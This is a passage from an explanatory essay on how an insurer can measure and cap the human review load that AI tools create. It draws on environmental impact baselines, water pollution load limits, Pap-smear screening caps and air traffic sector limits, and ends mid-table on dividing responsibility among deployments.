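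The people who fill in the entries want approval for their tools, so they have reason to underestimate the checking time. If every estimate were 20% too low, the four tools would appear to need 336 minutes instead of 420. The damage summarizer would seem to leave 88 minutes free and would pass without an assessment. Only the translation tool, which overloads the team, would trigger one. The insurer could correct the entries each quarter using time stamps from the review software. The 20% reserve is only an example, and an office with sharp peaks in workload or slow recruitment might need more.

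## Choosing a baseline when checking has already changed

The ledger shows how much checking time a team has left, but not how much worse its checking has become since it started using its first AI tool. To measure that decline, an organization must compare its reviewers' catch rate with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the next tool looks harmless or unacceptable.

### One team and three verdicts

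Suppose the insurer has run seeded-error tests since before it bought any AI. The claims team caught 90% of planted errors then and catches 75% now, with four tools in use. A pilot suggests the team would catch 73% with a fifth.

| Baseline | Catch rate at the baseline | Result with the fifth tool (73%) |
|---|---|---|
| Present condition | 75% | 2 points lower |
| Condition before the first tool | 90% | 17 points lower |
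| Target condition, here 80% | 80% | 7 points lower |

If the insurer refuses any tool that would bring the catch rate more than 5 points below the baseline, the fifth tool passes when the baseline is the present rate and fails under the other two baselines. The difference between baselines is larger when measured by missed errors. The team used to miss 10 in every 100 errors, now misses 25, and would miss 27 with the fifth tool, which is 8% more than today or 170% more than at the start.

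The present is the right baseline for estimating the fifth tool's own effect, but a rule based only on the present misses the accumulated loss. The four existing tools lowered the team's checking by 15 points, an average of 3.75 each, so all four could have passed the same 5-point rule. Measuring from the start captures the whole loss, but it would lead the committee to reject even a tool with no effect on checking, because the team is already 15 points down. Comparing the team with the target shows that it already falls short, whatever happens with the fifth tool. The committee can use all three figures: 15 points already lost, 2 more expected, and a result 7 points short of the target.

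Conditions may also be changing for other reasons. Environmental assessors therefore compare a project with the no-action alternative, which is what would happen without it. If an experienced reviewer is about to retire and the catch rate would fall to 74% anyway, the fifth tool accounts for only one point of the two-point drop.

Small losses are also very hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 73%, at the usual 5% significance level, the insurer would need to plant about 7,500 errors before the change and another 7,500 after it. For a fall from 90% to 73%, about 80 each time would be enough. An organization that only compares this quarter with the last will usually find no significant change, even if its reviewers are getting steadily worse.

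### How past losses drop out of the record

The biologist Daniel Pauly described this problem in fisheries in 1995 and called it the shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists measured declines from the fish stocks at the start of their own careers, so as stocks shrank, each generation took a smaller stock as normal. In an office, a generation may last only a few years. A claims manager who joined after the third tool has never seen the team catch 90% of errors, and may think 75% is normal for people doing this work.

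In a related argument about impact assessment, McCold and Saulsbury wrote in 1996 that an assessor who uses present conditions as the baseline leaves out the damage from earlier projects. Once a project is finished, its effects become part of the baseline for the next one.

The US Bureau of Land Management revised its land-use plans for the Bighorn Basin in Wyoming, and its *Cumulative Impacts* explains that the baseline conditions already include the impacts of all past and present actions. This avoids repetition in a long document. But a reader can't tell how much of the present state is damage unless the description of those conditions also covers how they came about.

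In its 1997 handbook, the Council on Environmental Quality told assessors to describe how human activity had altered existing conditions and to identify trends where possible. IAIA adds that the historical reference point should match the period the assessment covers. If the insurer counts every AI tool introduced since 2023, it needs a catch rate from before the first one was introduced.

Agencies faced a legal dispute over how much history they had to give the public. *History of the Cumulative Effects Analysis Requirement Under NEPA* (Schultz, 2012) describes the main case, *Lands Council v. Powell*. The US Forest Service planned to restore a watershed in an Idaho forest, partly by logging. Loggers had already harvested nearly 40,000 acres there since the 1960s, and the agency itself rated 12 of the 14 watersheds in the area as failing or at risk. In its study, the agency acknowledged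 that earlier logging had contributed, but it did not list the earlier projects or explain how each had caused harm. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that it had to include these details because they would help people predict the new project's effects.

Schultz found 12 appeals court cases between 1998 and 2009 in which opponents challenged how the Forest Service had dealt with other past, present or future projects. The agency lost eight.

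The Council responded to the Idaho ruling in June 2005 with a memo by its chairman, *Guidance on the Consideration of Past Actions in Cumulative Effects Analysis* (Connaughton, 2005). Under the memo, agencies could generally consider the current effects of all past actions in aggregate, "without delving into the historical details of individual past actions". They had to list the actions individually only if they could not otherwise describe the combined effect. Connaughton reasoned that an assessment is concerned with future effects, so the past matters only where it helps with the decision at hand.

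Connaughton still wanted agencies to describe concisely the present effects of past actions, and an effect is a difference from some earlier or alternative state. "The four tools have lowered our catch rate by 15 points" describes an effect, while "our catch rate is 75%" describes only a condition. But the memo set no reference date, so an agency could easily report only the condition.

The insurer can tell from a total that checking has become worse, but not what to do about it. If the translation tool caused 9 of the 15 lost points, withdrawing it would help far more than refusing the fifth tool. Listing four tools with known start dates also takes much less work than reconstructing four decades of logging. Connaughton suggested that agencies whose projects affect the same resource might compile baseline information together. The insurer's claims and complaints departments, which share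 two translation reviewers, could likewise share a single test of that pair.

The Council has marked the memo as withdrawn, so it is no longer in force. Harvard EELP, an environmental law program, reports that the Council withdrew 18 guidance memos on June 29, 2026, after rescinding the regulations behind them. This memo was probably one of the 18. According to the Department of Energy's *Notification of Withdrawal of Certain CEQ Guidance Documents* (2026), the Council will consider whether to update, reissue or replace the withdrawn documents.

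Other jurisdictions have not agreed on a baseline either. *The challenges and opportunities in cumulative effects assessment* compares four jurisdictions and finds that practitioners defined an impact differently, which affected how they determined baseline, scale and significance. Two competent assessors could therefore agree on every measurement and still reach opposite verdicts on the same project.

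Nelson and Shirley see some benefit in having to choose a baseline openly. An assessor who measures from pre-colonial conditions probably has a different idea of a healthy landscape than one who measures from the day before construction, and stating the baseline lets other people challenge those ideas. Similarly, if the insurer's committee measures only from 75%, it has in effect accepted the loss of the first 15 points, and its minutes should record that decision.

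### Why an old catch rate may not be comparable

The insurer in this example is probably unusual in having a catch rate from before AI, since most offices had little reason to plant errors in their own work. Many had no catch rate to measure, because adjusters wrote and posted letters without a second person reading them. Checking began only when the tool started drafting the letters.

Even if a baseline figure exists from before the AI tool was introduced, the kinds of errors may have changed since. An adjuster who types a repair total by hand may swap two digits, while an AI tool may copy every digit correctly but take the total from the wrong page. When the vendor replaces the model a few months later, that error may disappear and a different one may appear.

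This alone could produce the whole fall from 90% to 75%. Suppose reviewers have always caught 95% of obvious errors and 55% of subtle ones. If seven in eight planted errors were obvious in the first test, the catch rate was 0.875 × 95% + 0.125 × 55% = 90%. If the insurer now plants equal numbers of each, to match the mistakes its current tools make, the catch rate is 75%. The reviewers are as good as before, but more of the errors they face are subtle.

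To separate the two explanations, the insurer can keep one set of planted errors unchanged from year to year and use a second set that resembles current mistakes. The unchanged set will eventually become obsolete. The insurer could then link it to a newer set by running both in the same quarter, much as statisticians who track consumer prices link an old basket of goods to a new one when products disappear from the shops. If reviewers catch 75% of the old set and 68% of the new one, and a year later catch 66% of the new one, their performance has fallen by about 2 points, not the 9 points found by comparing the latest result with the old set. Each link adds some measurement error, so a series becomes less reliable as links accumulate.

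Human checking was also imperfect before AI tools. If a team caught 60% of errors before its first tool and catches 62% now, a comparison with the past shows no decline, even though more than a third of errors still get through.

Results for claimants can also improve while the catch rate falls. Suppose adjusters made a mistake in 40 of every 1,000 letters and colleagues caught 90% of them, so 4 faulty letters went out. If an AI tool makes a mistake in only 10 letters and reviewers catch 75%, then 2 or 3 go out. Claimants are better off, even though the team's checking is worse. But the insurer now relies more on the tool, and if a faulty update brought the error rate back to 40 per 1,000, 10 faulty letters would go out instead of 4. The insurer should therefore track both the catch rate and how many errors reach claimants. The second figure exists even for years when nobody checked the letters.

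### Recovering a lost baseline

An organization that never tested its reviewers before it adopted AI can still estimate in several ways how well they worked then. All of these estimates are biased, but the organization can often work out the direction of the bias beforehand.

**Old case files** are the most direct evidence. Experienced staff reread a random sample of claims from before the first AI tool was introduced and count the errors in the finished work. They will miss some errors, which makes the past look better than it was. They may also mistake sound decisions for errors because they apply current rules or don't know what a claimant said on the phone, which makes the past look worse. The insurer can reduce both problems by mixing old and recent files, removing the dates and giving them all to the same readers. But if AI-generated mistakes are harder to spot in a fluent letter, the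 recent files will still look better than they are. Old files also rarely show which errors a colleague corrected before the letter went out, so the insurer can usually calculate an error rate from them but not a catch rate.

**A team that adopts the tools later** can serve as a comparison. Suppose the motor claims team still works without AI. Over two years, its faulty letters rose from 4.0 to 4.5 per 100, while the household team's rose from 3 to 5. If both teams would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the tools account for 1.5 of the household team's 2 extra faulty letters per 100. Xu and colleagues used a similar comparison in their study of Copilot.

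The comparison is weaker if motor claims adopted AI later because its work is harder or its manager is skeptical, since either could affect the trend in errors. The team may also have been exposed to AI before adopting it, because repair shops may use it to write the invoices they send.

**A period without AI** is easy to arrange, because the insurer can switch a tool off for a fortnight or use an outage. But the adjusters must then write the letters themselves again, perhaps with fewer colleagues than before, and some may be out of practice, so the results will tend to underestimate how well the team once worked. The colonoscopy studies disagree about how much skill people lose.

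That bias can help set a minimum for the original rate. If the team catches 84% of planted errors with the tools off and 75% of the same kinds with them on, the original rate was probably at least 84%, unless training or staffing has improved since. The 9-point gap also suggests how much the insurer could recover quickly by removing the tools. If the insurer knows the original rate was 90%, the other 6 points may reflect lost skill, departed staff or disruption from the experiment. An unplanned outage is weaker evidence, because people coping with a failure don't work normally.

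**Staggered introduction** is the best way to measure the next tool's effect, but it can't show what checking was like before the first tool. The insurer could draw lots so that three of its six reviewers start using the fifth tool in March and the other three in June. Until June, both groups would handle similar claims in the same season, but only one would have the new tool. Drawing lots avoids filling the first group with volunteers, who might be the reviewers most enthusiastic about AI.

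Reviewers still waiting for the tool may help their colleagues with the extra checking, which would make the tool look less burdensome than it is. Six people are also too few to detect a loss of 2 points. A company with 40 claims offices could randomize whole offices instead, which would provide more data and keep the extra work within each office.

If old files, a late-adopting team and a fortnight without AI all suggest that checking used to be better, the insurer has good reason to believe it, even if the three estimates differ. Their agreement would be less convincing if they shared a bias, for example if all three relied on the same senior adjuster's judgment of what counts as an error.

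### A minimum catch rate for each kind of harm

Alternatively, the insurer could decide how good the checking has to be, without using a historical baseline. It could set a minimum catch rate for each kind of harm instead of a single target of 80%. In the example below, each test contains equal numbers of the three kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Minimum | Before AI | Now | With the fifth tool |
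|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a valid claim | 90% | 96% | 91% | 86% |
| Wrong payment | 75% | 92% | 80% | 79% |
| Misleading wording | 50% | 82% | 54% | 54% |
| Average | | 90% | 75% | 73% |

The team meets every minimum today. With the fifth tool, it would fall 4 points below the minimum for refusals of valid claims, the most serious kind of error, even though the average would drop by only 2 points. The committee could reject the tool, or approve it on the condition that reviewers check refusals first each morning and the catch rate for them stays above 90%. The insurer doesn't need the "Before AI" column to make this decision.

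A fixed standard also has the advantage of staying the same when staff change. A team that was always poor at checking can't pass merely because it hasn't got worse. The standard also addresses what claimants care about, which is whether somebody will notice a wrongful refusal, rather than whether the insurer was better at this in 2022.

But somebody has to choose the numbers, and the 90% minimum in this example has no scientific basis. People will disagree about what they should be, which is why Chan and colleagues track changes instead of absolute levels. Managers who disagree about whether the minimum should be 85% or 90% might still accept that a fall of 15 points from an earlier level needs an explanation.

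A minimum can also allow checking to get much worse, as when the team's catch rate for misleading wording fell from 82% to 54% without breaking the rule. Water regulators in the United States face the same problem with rivers that are cleaner than the law requires, and their antidegradation rules restrict new pollution there even though the water still meets its standard. The insurer could add a similar rule that triggers an investigation when the catch rate for any kind of error falls more than 10 points below its best reliable result. Because the best result stays the same when the catch rate falls, a series of small losses would eventually trigger the rule.

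A fixed standard also doesn't solve the problem of changing errors. A department under pressure could reach 90% by planting more obvious mistakes. The insurer would have to keep the difficulty of the test constant, and link old and new sets of errors as it would for a historical comparison. It would also need to plant enough errors of each kind. For example, it would need about 480 wrongful refusals to have an 80% chance of showing that a team with a true rate of 86% falls short of 90%.

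The fixed standard is still the better main test for approving new tools, because most organizations can't reconstruct their history well enough to base a refusal on it. They still need the present baseline to estimate what a particular tool contributes, and a historical one to notice slow decline. An organization with no records should test its reviewers before it adds another tool and use the result as its first fixed reference point, much as the Chesapeake Bay cleanup measures progress from 2009. The insurer should label such a result "after four tools", so that nobody later mistakes it for a measure of how well people checked before AI.

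## Setting a ceiling on the total review load

After an organization chooses a minimum catch rate, it still needs to know how much work its reviewers can take on before their catch rate falls below that minimum. Water regulators do something similar when they turn a clean water standard into a daily limit on pollution.

### The formula for a river

The equation in EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* is

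TMDL = ΣWLA + ΣLA + MOS,

where Σ means "the sum of". A wasteload allocation (WLA) is the share of one point source, such as a sewage works. A load allocation (LA) covers nonpoint sources and natural background, such as phosphorus from the local rock. The last term is the margin of safety (MOS). Under a rule published by the Wisconsin Legislature, the state also subtracts a reserve capacity before it divides the rest, which leaves room for future sources.

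The total load can't exceed the river's loading capacity, which depends on the water quality standard. In the simplest case, a state calculates this capacity by multiplying the highest permitted concentration by the flow. Suppose the standard allows 0.1 grams of phosphorus per cubic meter, and the river carries 2 cubic meters a second in a dry summer. The river can take 17.3 kilograms of phosphorus a day. The state might allocate 8 kilograms to sewage works and 7.6 to fields and background sources, and keep the remaining 1.7 as a margin.

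At a flow of 10 cubic meters a second, the same river could take 86 kilograms. A budget based on that flow would fail every dry summer, so federal rules require states to account for seasonal variation and "critical conditions" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Total maximum daily loads (TMDL) and individual water quality-based effluent limitations*, 2013). The EPA's *Guidance for Water Quality-based Decisions* (1991) recommends using a reasonable worst case. For a factory pipe that discharges steadily, this is often the lowest seven-day flow expected once in ten years. For runoff, it is usually wet weather, when rain washes pollutants off the land. The Chesapeake Bay Program (2009) notes that the EPA prescribes no method for choosing these conditions, and that its regional office accepted any scientifically sound approach.

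A good standard also specifies the averaging period and how often the limit may be exceeded. For short-term toxic effects on aquatic life, the 1991 guidance applies the limit to the one-hour average concentration and allows that average to exceed it no more than once in three years. A catch rate needs similar terms, because a team that must reach 80% every hour has a much harder task than one that must average 80% over a month.

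### A ceiling for a claims office

The terms translate as follows. The right-hand column is an untested analogy.

| Term | River | Claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Highest permitted concentration | Minimum catch rate |
| Loading capacity | Largest load at which the river meets the standard | Largest review load at which reviewers keep up the catch rate |
| ΣWLA | Outlets with permits | Registered AI deployments |
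| ΣLA | Runoff and natural background | Everyday staff use of AI, and AI-written material from outside |
| MOS | Load left unallocated | Minutes left unallocated |

Suppose the insurer has a larger claims office with ten reviewers, who together have 3,600 minutes a day for checking. It has set a minimum catch rate of 80% and plants 400 errors at each of four workloads to find the loading capacity. It creates the lighter days by postponing work that can wait, because if it compared naturally quiet days with busy ones, the difficult claims that follow a storm would distort the result.

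| Review load (minutes per day) | Catch rate | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 86% | 82% to 89% |
| 2,700 | 84% | 80% to 87% |
| 3,000 | 81% | 77% to 85% |
| 3,300 | 73% | 68% to 77% |

The measured catch rate stays above 80% up to 3,000 minutes, so this is the ceiling. It is 600 minutes below the time available because these reviewers start to miss more errors before they run out of time. But the true rate at 3,000 minutes could be as low as 77%. The plausible range is entirely at or above 80% only up to 2,700 minutes, so the insurer keeps a safety margin of 300 minutes.

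The office has ten registered deployments, each of which needs 240 minutes of checking a day. Everyday staff use of AI adds 480 minutes, for a total of 2,880. Each registered deployment takes only 8% of the ceiling, but the insurer has only 2,700 minutes to allocate, so the office is already 180 over. An eleventh deployment of the same size would bring the total to 3,120 and exceed the ceiling itself. If the insurer also wanted a reserve for one future deployment, it would have 2,460 minutes to allocate and be 420 over. The formula doesn't determine who should give up the excess minutes.

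The 480 minutes for everyday use is the least reliable figure because it comes from staff diaries. If the true figure were 620, the office would already be above 3,000. The EPA recommends larger margins where models are weak, and by the same reasoning an office with many unregistered tools should keep a larger margin than its test results alone suggest.

The single 80% minimum is also a simplification. An insurer with separate minimums for wrongful refusals, wrong payments and misleading wording would find the highest load that meets each minimum, then use the lowest of the three loads as its ceiling.

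The office's critical conditions are staff holidays and storms. In August, when three of the ten reviewers are on holiday, the ceiling falls to about 2,100 minutes if it shrinks in proportion to staff. After a storm, a 25% increase in work from the registered deployments would bring the load to 3,480 minutes. These conditions can easily coincide, unlike a drought and a flood on a river, which rarely occur in the same week. The insurer could set a lower ceiling for August and pause tools whose work can wait.

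### Daily limits on reading slides

US law already sets a ceiling on one kind of human checking, the screening of Pap tests. Cytotechnologists examine cells from these tests under a microscope for early signs of cervical cancer. Most slides are normal, but a missed abnormality can be fatal. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* traces the limit to a 1987 *Wall Street Journal* story about overworked "Pap mills", which preceded the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988.

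The current federal rule, 42 CFR 493.1274, allows one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over a workday of at least eight hours. The limit applies to the person's total across all laboratories where they work, and it falls in proportion for people who spend only part of the day on slides.

The 100 slides are an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use the number as a performance target. A supervisor must also set an individual limit for each screener, based on measured performance, and reassess it at least every six months. Someone else reexamines at least 10% of the cases the screener judged negative, and the supervisor compares the screener's findings with confirmed diagnoses. An insurer could copy this arrangement almost directly, with seeded-error tests in place of the reexamination.

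The number itself has a weaker basis. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), attributes it to expert consensus. States can set stricter limits. New York's current limit is 80 gynecologic slides a day, but the state proposed raising it to 100 in August 2026, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026).

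Automated imaging made it harder to count slides toward a daily limit. The ThinPrep Imaging System, which the FDA approved in 2003, selects 22 small areas of each slide for the screener to look at. The screener can report the slide as negative if all of them look normal, but must examine the whole slide if any looks abnormal. The manufacturer's instructions, which laboratories have to follow, allowed up to 200 slides a day. A rival system approved in 2008 had a limit of 170 (Gagnon, 2012, *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*).

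By 2010, inspectors had found that laboratories were calculating workloads incorrectly, so the FDA clarified the method. A slide counts as 0.5 if the screener looks only at the selected areas, 1 for a full examination alone, and 1.5 for both. A screener's weighted total may not exceed 100 a day. Over a 480-minute day, this allows 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2 minutes per slide, respectively. A screener can still read 200 machine-assisted slides in a day, but only if none needs a full examination.

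### Whether the slide limits kept accuracy up

None of these documents compares accuracy before and after the 1988 law, and many laboratories may have stayed below the ceiling anyway. The American Society for Clinical Pathology (ASCP, 2012) cited a survey in which 59 of 67 New York laboratories reported rates below 70 slides a day. Studies of what happens when screeners speed up provide better evidence.

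In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) followed three screeners at an Indianapolis laboratory for eight weeks. The screeners used the ThinPrep imager and had no other duties. They worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three more, and finally tried to go about 15% faster still. Their colleagues rescreened every slide.

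| | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| False-negative fraction | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The screeners later said they had saved time by not looking outside the selected areas, ignoring subtle signs that would normally have prompted a full examination, and no longer discussing difficult cases with colleagues. They sometimes couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They did not think they could keep up the pace.

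The evidence is limited because only three screeners took part, the fast phase always came last, and the rise in false negatives could be chance (P = 0.08). The published counts also don't all match the percentages. The individual screeners' figures imply that they reported 8.6% of slides as abnormal in the last phase, not 8.3%, though this is still a clear fall.

By the FDA's later formula, the fastest phase averaged only about 83 weighted slides a day, so the screeners seem to have lost accuracy while below the federal maximum of 100 for a full day. Elsheikh (2015) reports similar results from another study of three screeners, who used the rival imager. Elsheikh also summarizes a review of earlier ThinPrep research, which counted every slide as one. In that research, the imager helped screeners find more high-grade abnormalities at 60 to 103 slides a day, but not above 103.

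In 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that a laboratory average no more than 70 weighted slides a day, or about 100 actual slides if screeners examine a fifth of them in full. The federal maximum remains 100 weighted slides. That maximum may prevent the most extreme workloads, but the evidence suggests it is too high to protect accuracy by itself for machine-assisted slides.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, which were on average less likely to be valid.

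### Aircraft in a sector

Air traffic control keeps human workload down by limiting how many aircraft reach each controller. A controller or small team manages one block of airspace, called a sector. The US Federal Aviation Administration gives each sector an alert value, measured in aircraft present at the same time. The standard value depends on how long flights stay in the sector, from 5 aircraft if they cross it in three minutes to 18 if they take twelve minutes or more. When forecast traffic exceeds the value, traffic managers can delay or reroute flights, or split the sector between more controllers. They can also adjust the value to suit conditions.

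Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, has estimated capacity by simulating controllers' tasks. Its method treats controllers as overloaded when their tasks take up 70% of an hour, or 42 minutes. The same rule would give the claims office a ceiling of 2,520 minutes instead of 3,000. Controllers need more slack than claims reviewers because they can't put off dealing with an aircraft until the next morning.

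Collisions are too rare to show whether any particular alert value is right. The number of aircraft is also only a proxy for workload, because aircraft that climb or cross each other's paths need more attention than aircraft flying in a steady stream at one altitude.

### Minutes as a proxy for missed errors

A ceiling in minutes has the same weakness. The insurer cares about errors that reach claimants, but it limits review minutes because it can count those minutes every day.

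A federal court considered a proxy of this kind in *Virginia Department of Transportation v. EPA* (2013). Accotink Creek no longer supported a healthy population of the small animals that live on a stream bed, and the EPA blamed mainly sediment. The agency limited the flow of stormwater into the creek rather than the sediment itself, because heavy runoff carries sediment and erodes the banks. The state's transport department and Fairfax County sued and won. The Clean Water Act authorizes maximum loads for pollutants, and both sides agreed that sediment is a pollutant and stormwater is not. The EPA's 1991 guidance had accepted limits on measurable non-chemical factors, but an agency can't widen a statute through guidance.

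The ruling decided what the EPA had the authority to limit, not whether flow was a good measure of sediment. An insurer is free to limit minutes, but the limit's usefulness depends on how closely minutes track missed errors. Virginia's later work on the creek illustrates the risk of limiting a proxy. The state set separate limits for sediment and for chloride, much of which comes from road salt. A limit on stormwater flow would not have directly controlled the salt.

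Review minutes can even fall because reviewers check less carefully. If the ten reviewers rush and finish their 2,880 minutes of work in 2,500, the office will appear from its time stamps to have dropped below its limit. The slide count has the same flaw. In the Indianapolis study, the average slide would have counted as 0.75 at the usual pace and 0.70 at the fastest, only because the screeners examined fewer slides in full. The American Society of Cytopathology tried to prevent this by recommending that screeners fully examine at least 15% of slides or twice the rate of abnormal findings, whichever is greater.

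Gutierrez proposed adjusting the weights to each screener's recent speed, perhaps over the previous two to four weeks. This would account for differences between screeners, but one who rushed for a month could get lower weights and so a higher limit. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a fixed range, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

The insurer can avoid part of the problem by basing the load on how long a careful check takes, not how long reviewers actually spend. Some work will still go uncounted, such as the hospital alerts that took five seconds each and were mostly ignored by clinicians. The insurer should use minutes to make daily decisions and run seeded-error tests to check whether the ceiling is still right. If the catch rate drops below 80% at 2,700 minutes, the ceiling is too high, even if nobody has exceeded it.

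### Hiring and sampling

The simplest way to raise the ceiling is to hire. An eleventh reviewer who works as well as the other ten would raise it to 3,300 minutes. With the same 300-minute margin, the insurer could then allocate 3,000 minutes, which is enough for the current 2,880 but not for another deployment that needs 240. The new reviewer would also need training, and in some fields there are few people to hire. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, a 2026 paper on slide screening, describes staffing as one of the main constraints on laboratories, partly because of workforce shortages and rising volumes.

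Naito argues that hiring only postpones overload when the work grows by a steady percentage each year. If *s* is capacity divided by load at the start, *g* the yearly growth of the load, and capacity stays constant, then

years until overload = ln(*s*) / ln(1 + *g*).

If the review load grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point when it exceeds their capacity by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. Hiring a fixed number of reviewers each year extends these delays, but a load that grows by a constant percentage eventually exceeds what they can review.

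This follows from the assumptions, but Naito restricts the argument to institutions where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices. Most of the claims office's load comes from tools that the insurer chose and can switch off, so hiring may well keep up. The argument applies better to letters that claimants write with AI, because the insurer doesn't control how many arrive.

Sampling reduces the demand for checking without increasing reviewers' capacity. If reviewers checked a random quarter of one deployment's outputs, its load would fall from 240 minutes to 60, saving exactly enough time to bring the office back within its limit. But if the deployment produces 20 faulty outputs a day and reviewers catch 80% of those they see, sampling would reduce the number they stop each day from 16 to an average of 4. The catch rate must therefore be calculated over all faulty outputs, including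 those nobody reviewed. Otherwise, the insurer could meet any ceiling on review load by checking less.

Reviewing the riskiest outputs can work better than reviewing a random sample, as the tests of clinical AI agents showed, but only if a tool's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Laboratories use both methods in their 10% recheck of negative cases, which includes a random selection and patients with an above-average risk of cancer.

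### AI that checks AI

An AI checker could save much more time, depending on what reviewers stop doing. Suppose the drafting tool produces 100 faulty letters, and reviewers working alone would catch 80. The insurer adds an AI checker that catches 70 of the 100.

| Arrangement | Faulty letters sent |
|---|---|
| Reviewers check everything, with no AI checker | 20 |
| Reviewers also check everything the AI checker clears, and catch 80% of the remaining errors | 6 |
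| The same, but the remaining errors are harder and reviewers catch 40% | 18 |
| Reviewers skip everything the AI checker clears | 30 |

Only the last arrangement saves much of the reviewers' time, and it lets more errors through than the reviewers did alone. It would match them only if the checker missed no more than 20 of the 100. The third row shows that the insurer can't just multiply the two catch rates, because the second check adds much less than it appears to if the checker and the reviewers find the same errors difficult.

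Naito rejects AI checking as a solution where a person remains accountable, because somebody must then verify the checker. This argument concerns responsibility and includes no measurements of how well AI checkers perform. The need for verification does not by itself rule out AI checking, because a person can test the checker on a few hundred planted errors instead of rereading everything it has cleared. However, the result holds only for the kinds of error in the test.

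Naito also warns that a higher volume can outweigh a lower error rate. If AI triples the number of applications to a regulator while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. Likewise, an insurer that uses the time saved by an AI checker to approve more deployments could send out more faulty letters than before.

With slide imaging, people counted such a gain too early. The 200-slide limit rested on trials that did not record the time spent on each slide. One screener's reported average was 230 slides a day, but that person worked only about four and a half hours a day and would have read about 130 slides in that time. The trial's researchers had scaled the figure up to eight hours without allowing for breaks or fatigue. Elsheikh concludes that faster screening cancels out the accuracy gained from the imager. A laboratory can use the gain to find more disease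 or to read more slides, but it can't use the whole gain for both.

The newer Genius Digital Diagnostics System, which uses AI to select cells from each slide and present them on a screen, raises the same issue. *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, published by Murphy and colleagues in September 2025, found that review took 70.1 seconds per case, compared with 138.0 with the older imager. Agreement with the final diagnosis was similar. The saving is substantial, but 70.1 seconds per case works out to 411 cases in an eight-hour day, and treating that number as a safe workload would repeat the earlier mistake. Hologic, the manufacturer, recommends in its 2024 instructions that the laboratory's technical supervisor set individual workload limits for people who use the system.

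The claims office could follow the same principle and keep its ceiling at 3,000 minutes until a seeded-error test at the higher workload, with the AI checker running, shows a catch rate of at least 80% across all outputs. Until the office has that result, any saving is a forecast, and environmental agencies have often credited reductions before they happened. The office would repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

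### Limiting what reaches the reviewers

If the ceiling can't rise fast enough, an organization can limit the work that comes in. Naito proposes this for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI has made submissions cheap to write. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. Naito's basic condition is

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

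where *V* is the number of items, *L* the reviewer time each one needs, and *C* the time available for proper review. This is close to the claims office's calculation, and Naito would also set the cap below the point at which error rates start to rise and use planted errors to check it.

The Flow-by-Flow design has three parts. A score estimates the work in each submission from features that software can count, such as pages, claims and references, without judging the quality of the content. A cap limits the total time that reviewers spend in each period. Submissions with high scores, or from people who have used up their allowance, can still get in, but for each one the sender must give up something that money can't replace.

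The score multiplies the features that exceed the typical value. An application with twice the usual pages, claims and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, while one with ten times the usual pages and few claims or references scores 10. In Naito's illustration, the applicant has to wait at an office that verifies identity, for example for two hours multiplied by a factor that rises with the score. Someone who sends thousands of AI-written applications would have to wait thousands of times. Naito doesn't recommend this version, because it would burden disabled people and those who live far away, and wealthy applicants could hire others to wait. Limits on the number of submissions per person are more practical, and in 2026 the preprint server arXiv introduced a limit of two a month.

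Nobody has tried the full design. Naito compared it with strengthening human review alone in 100,000 simulations with assumed growth rates. The full design delayed overload for longer in 91% of them, and the median gain across all runs was three years. But it did better in fewer than half of the runs where applicants learned within about six years to write submissions that avoid a high score. The limit on submissions was more robust than the score. Nobody had measured the score's effect, so these percentages depend on the simulations' assumptions and can't be used to predict what an institution would gain.

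The cap keeps reviewers from working beyond the set time, but they may not finish their reviews. If the claims office stopped checking at 2,700 minutes a day and left its tools running, its backlog would grow by 180 minutes each day.

The insurer can keep excess work out of its review queue more easily than a patent office can, because it can limit how many outputs its own tools produce. It must still answer every letter claimants send.

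## Dividing the load and the responsibility among deployments

The claims office has to cut its review load by 180 minutes a day, to 2,700. The managers will probably begin by arguing about who caused the overload. This is a question of attribution, or how much each deployment has contributed to a problem. Who should cut back is a separate question of allocation, or how much each deployment may contribute from now on.

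### Who caused the overload

Suppose a small branch of the insurer has a ceiling of 100 reviewer-minutes a day. Its drafting tool needs 50 minutes of checking, its invoice reader 40 and its report summarizer 30. The total is 120, so the branch is 20 minutes over.

Under the common "but for" test in law, something is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Without the drafting tool the load would be 70 minutes, without the invoice reader 80, and without the summarizer 90. Removing any one of them ends the overload, so under this test each is responsible for all 20 minutes, and the shares add up to 60. The branch can conclude that withdrawing one tool would be enough, but the test doesn't divide the 20 minutes among the three.

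The branch could instead blame whichever tool arrived last, or divide the 20 minutes in proportion to load. It could also use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. This method considers every order in which the tools could have arrived. A tool's contribution in each order is the amount by which the overload grows when it joins, and its share is its average contribution over all the orders.

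Three tools can be added in six orders. Any two of them together need at most 90 minutes, so overload starts only when the third is added.

| Order of arrival | Drafting tool | Invoice reader | Summarizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, invoices, summaries | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Drafting, summaries, invoices | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Invoices, drafting, summaries | 0 | 0 | 20 |
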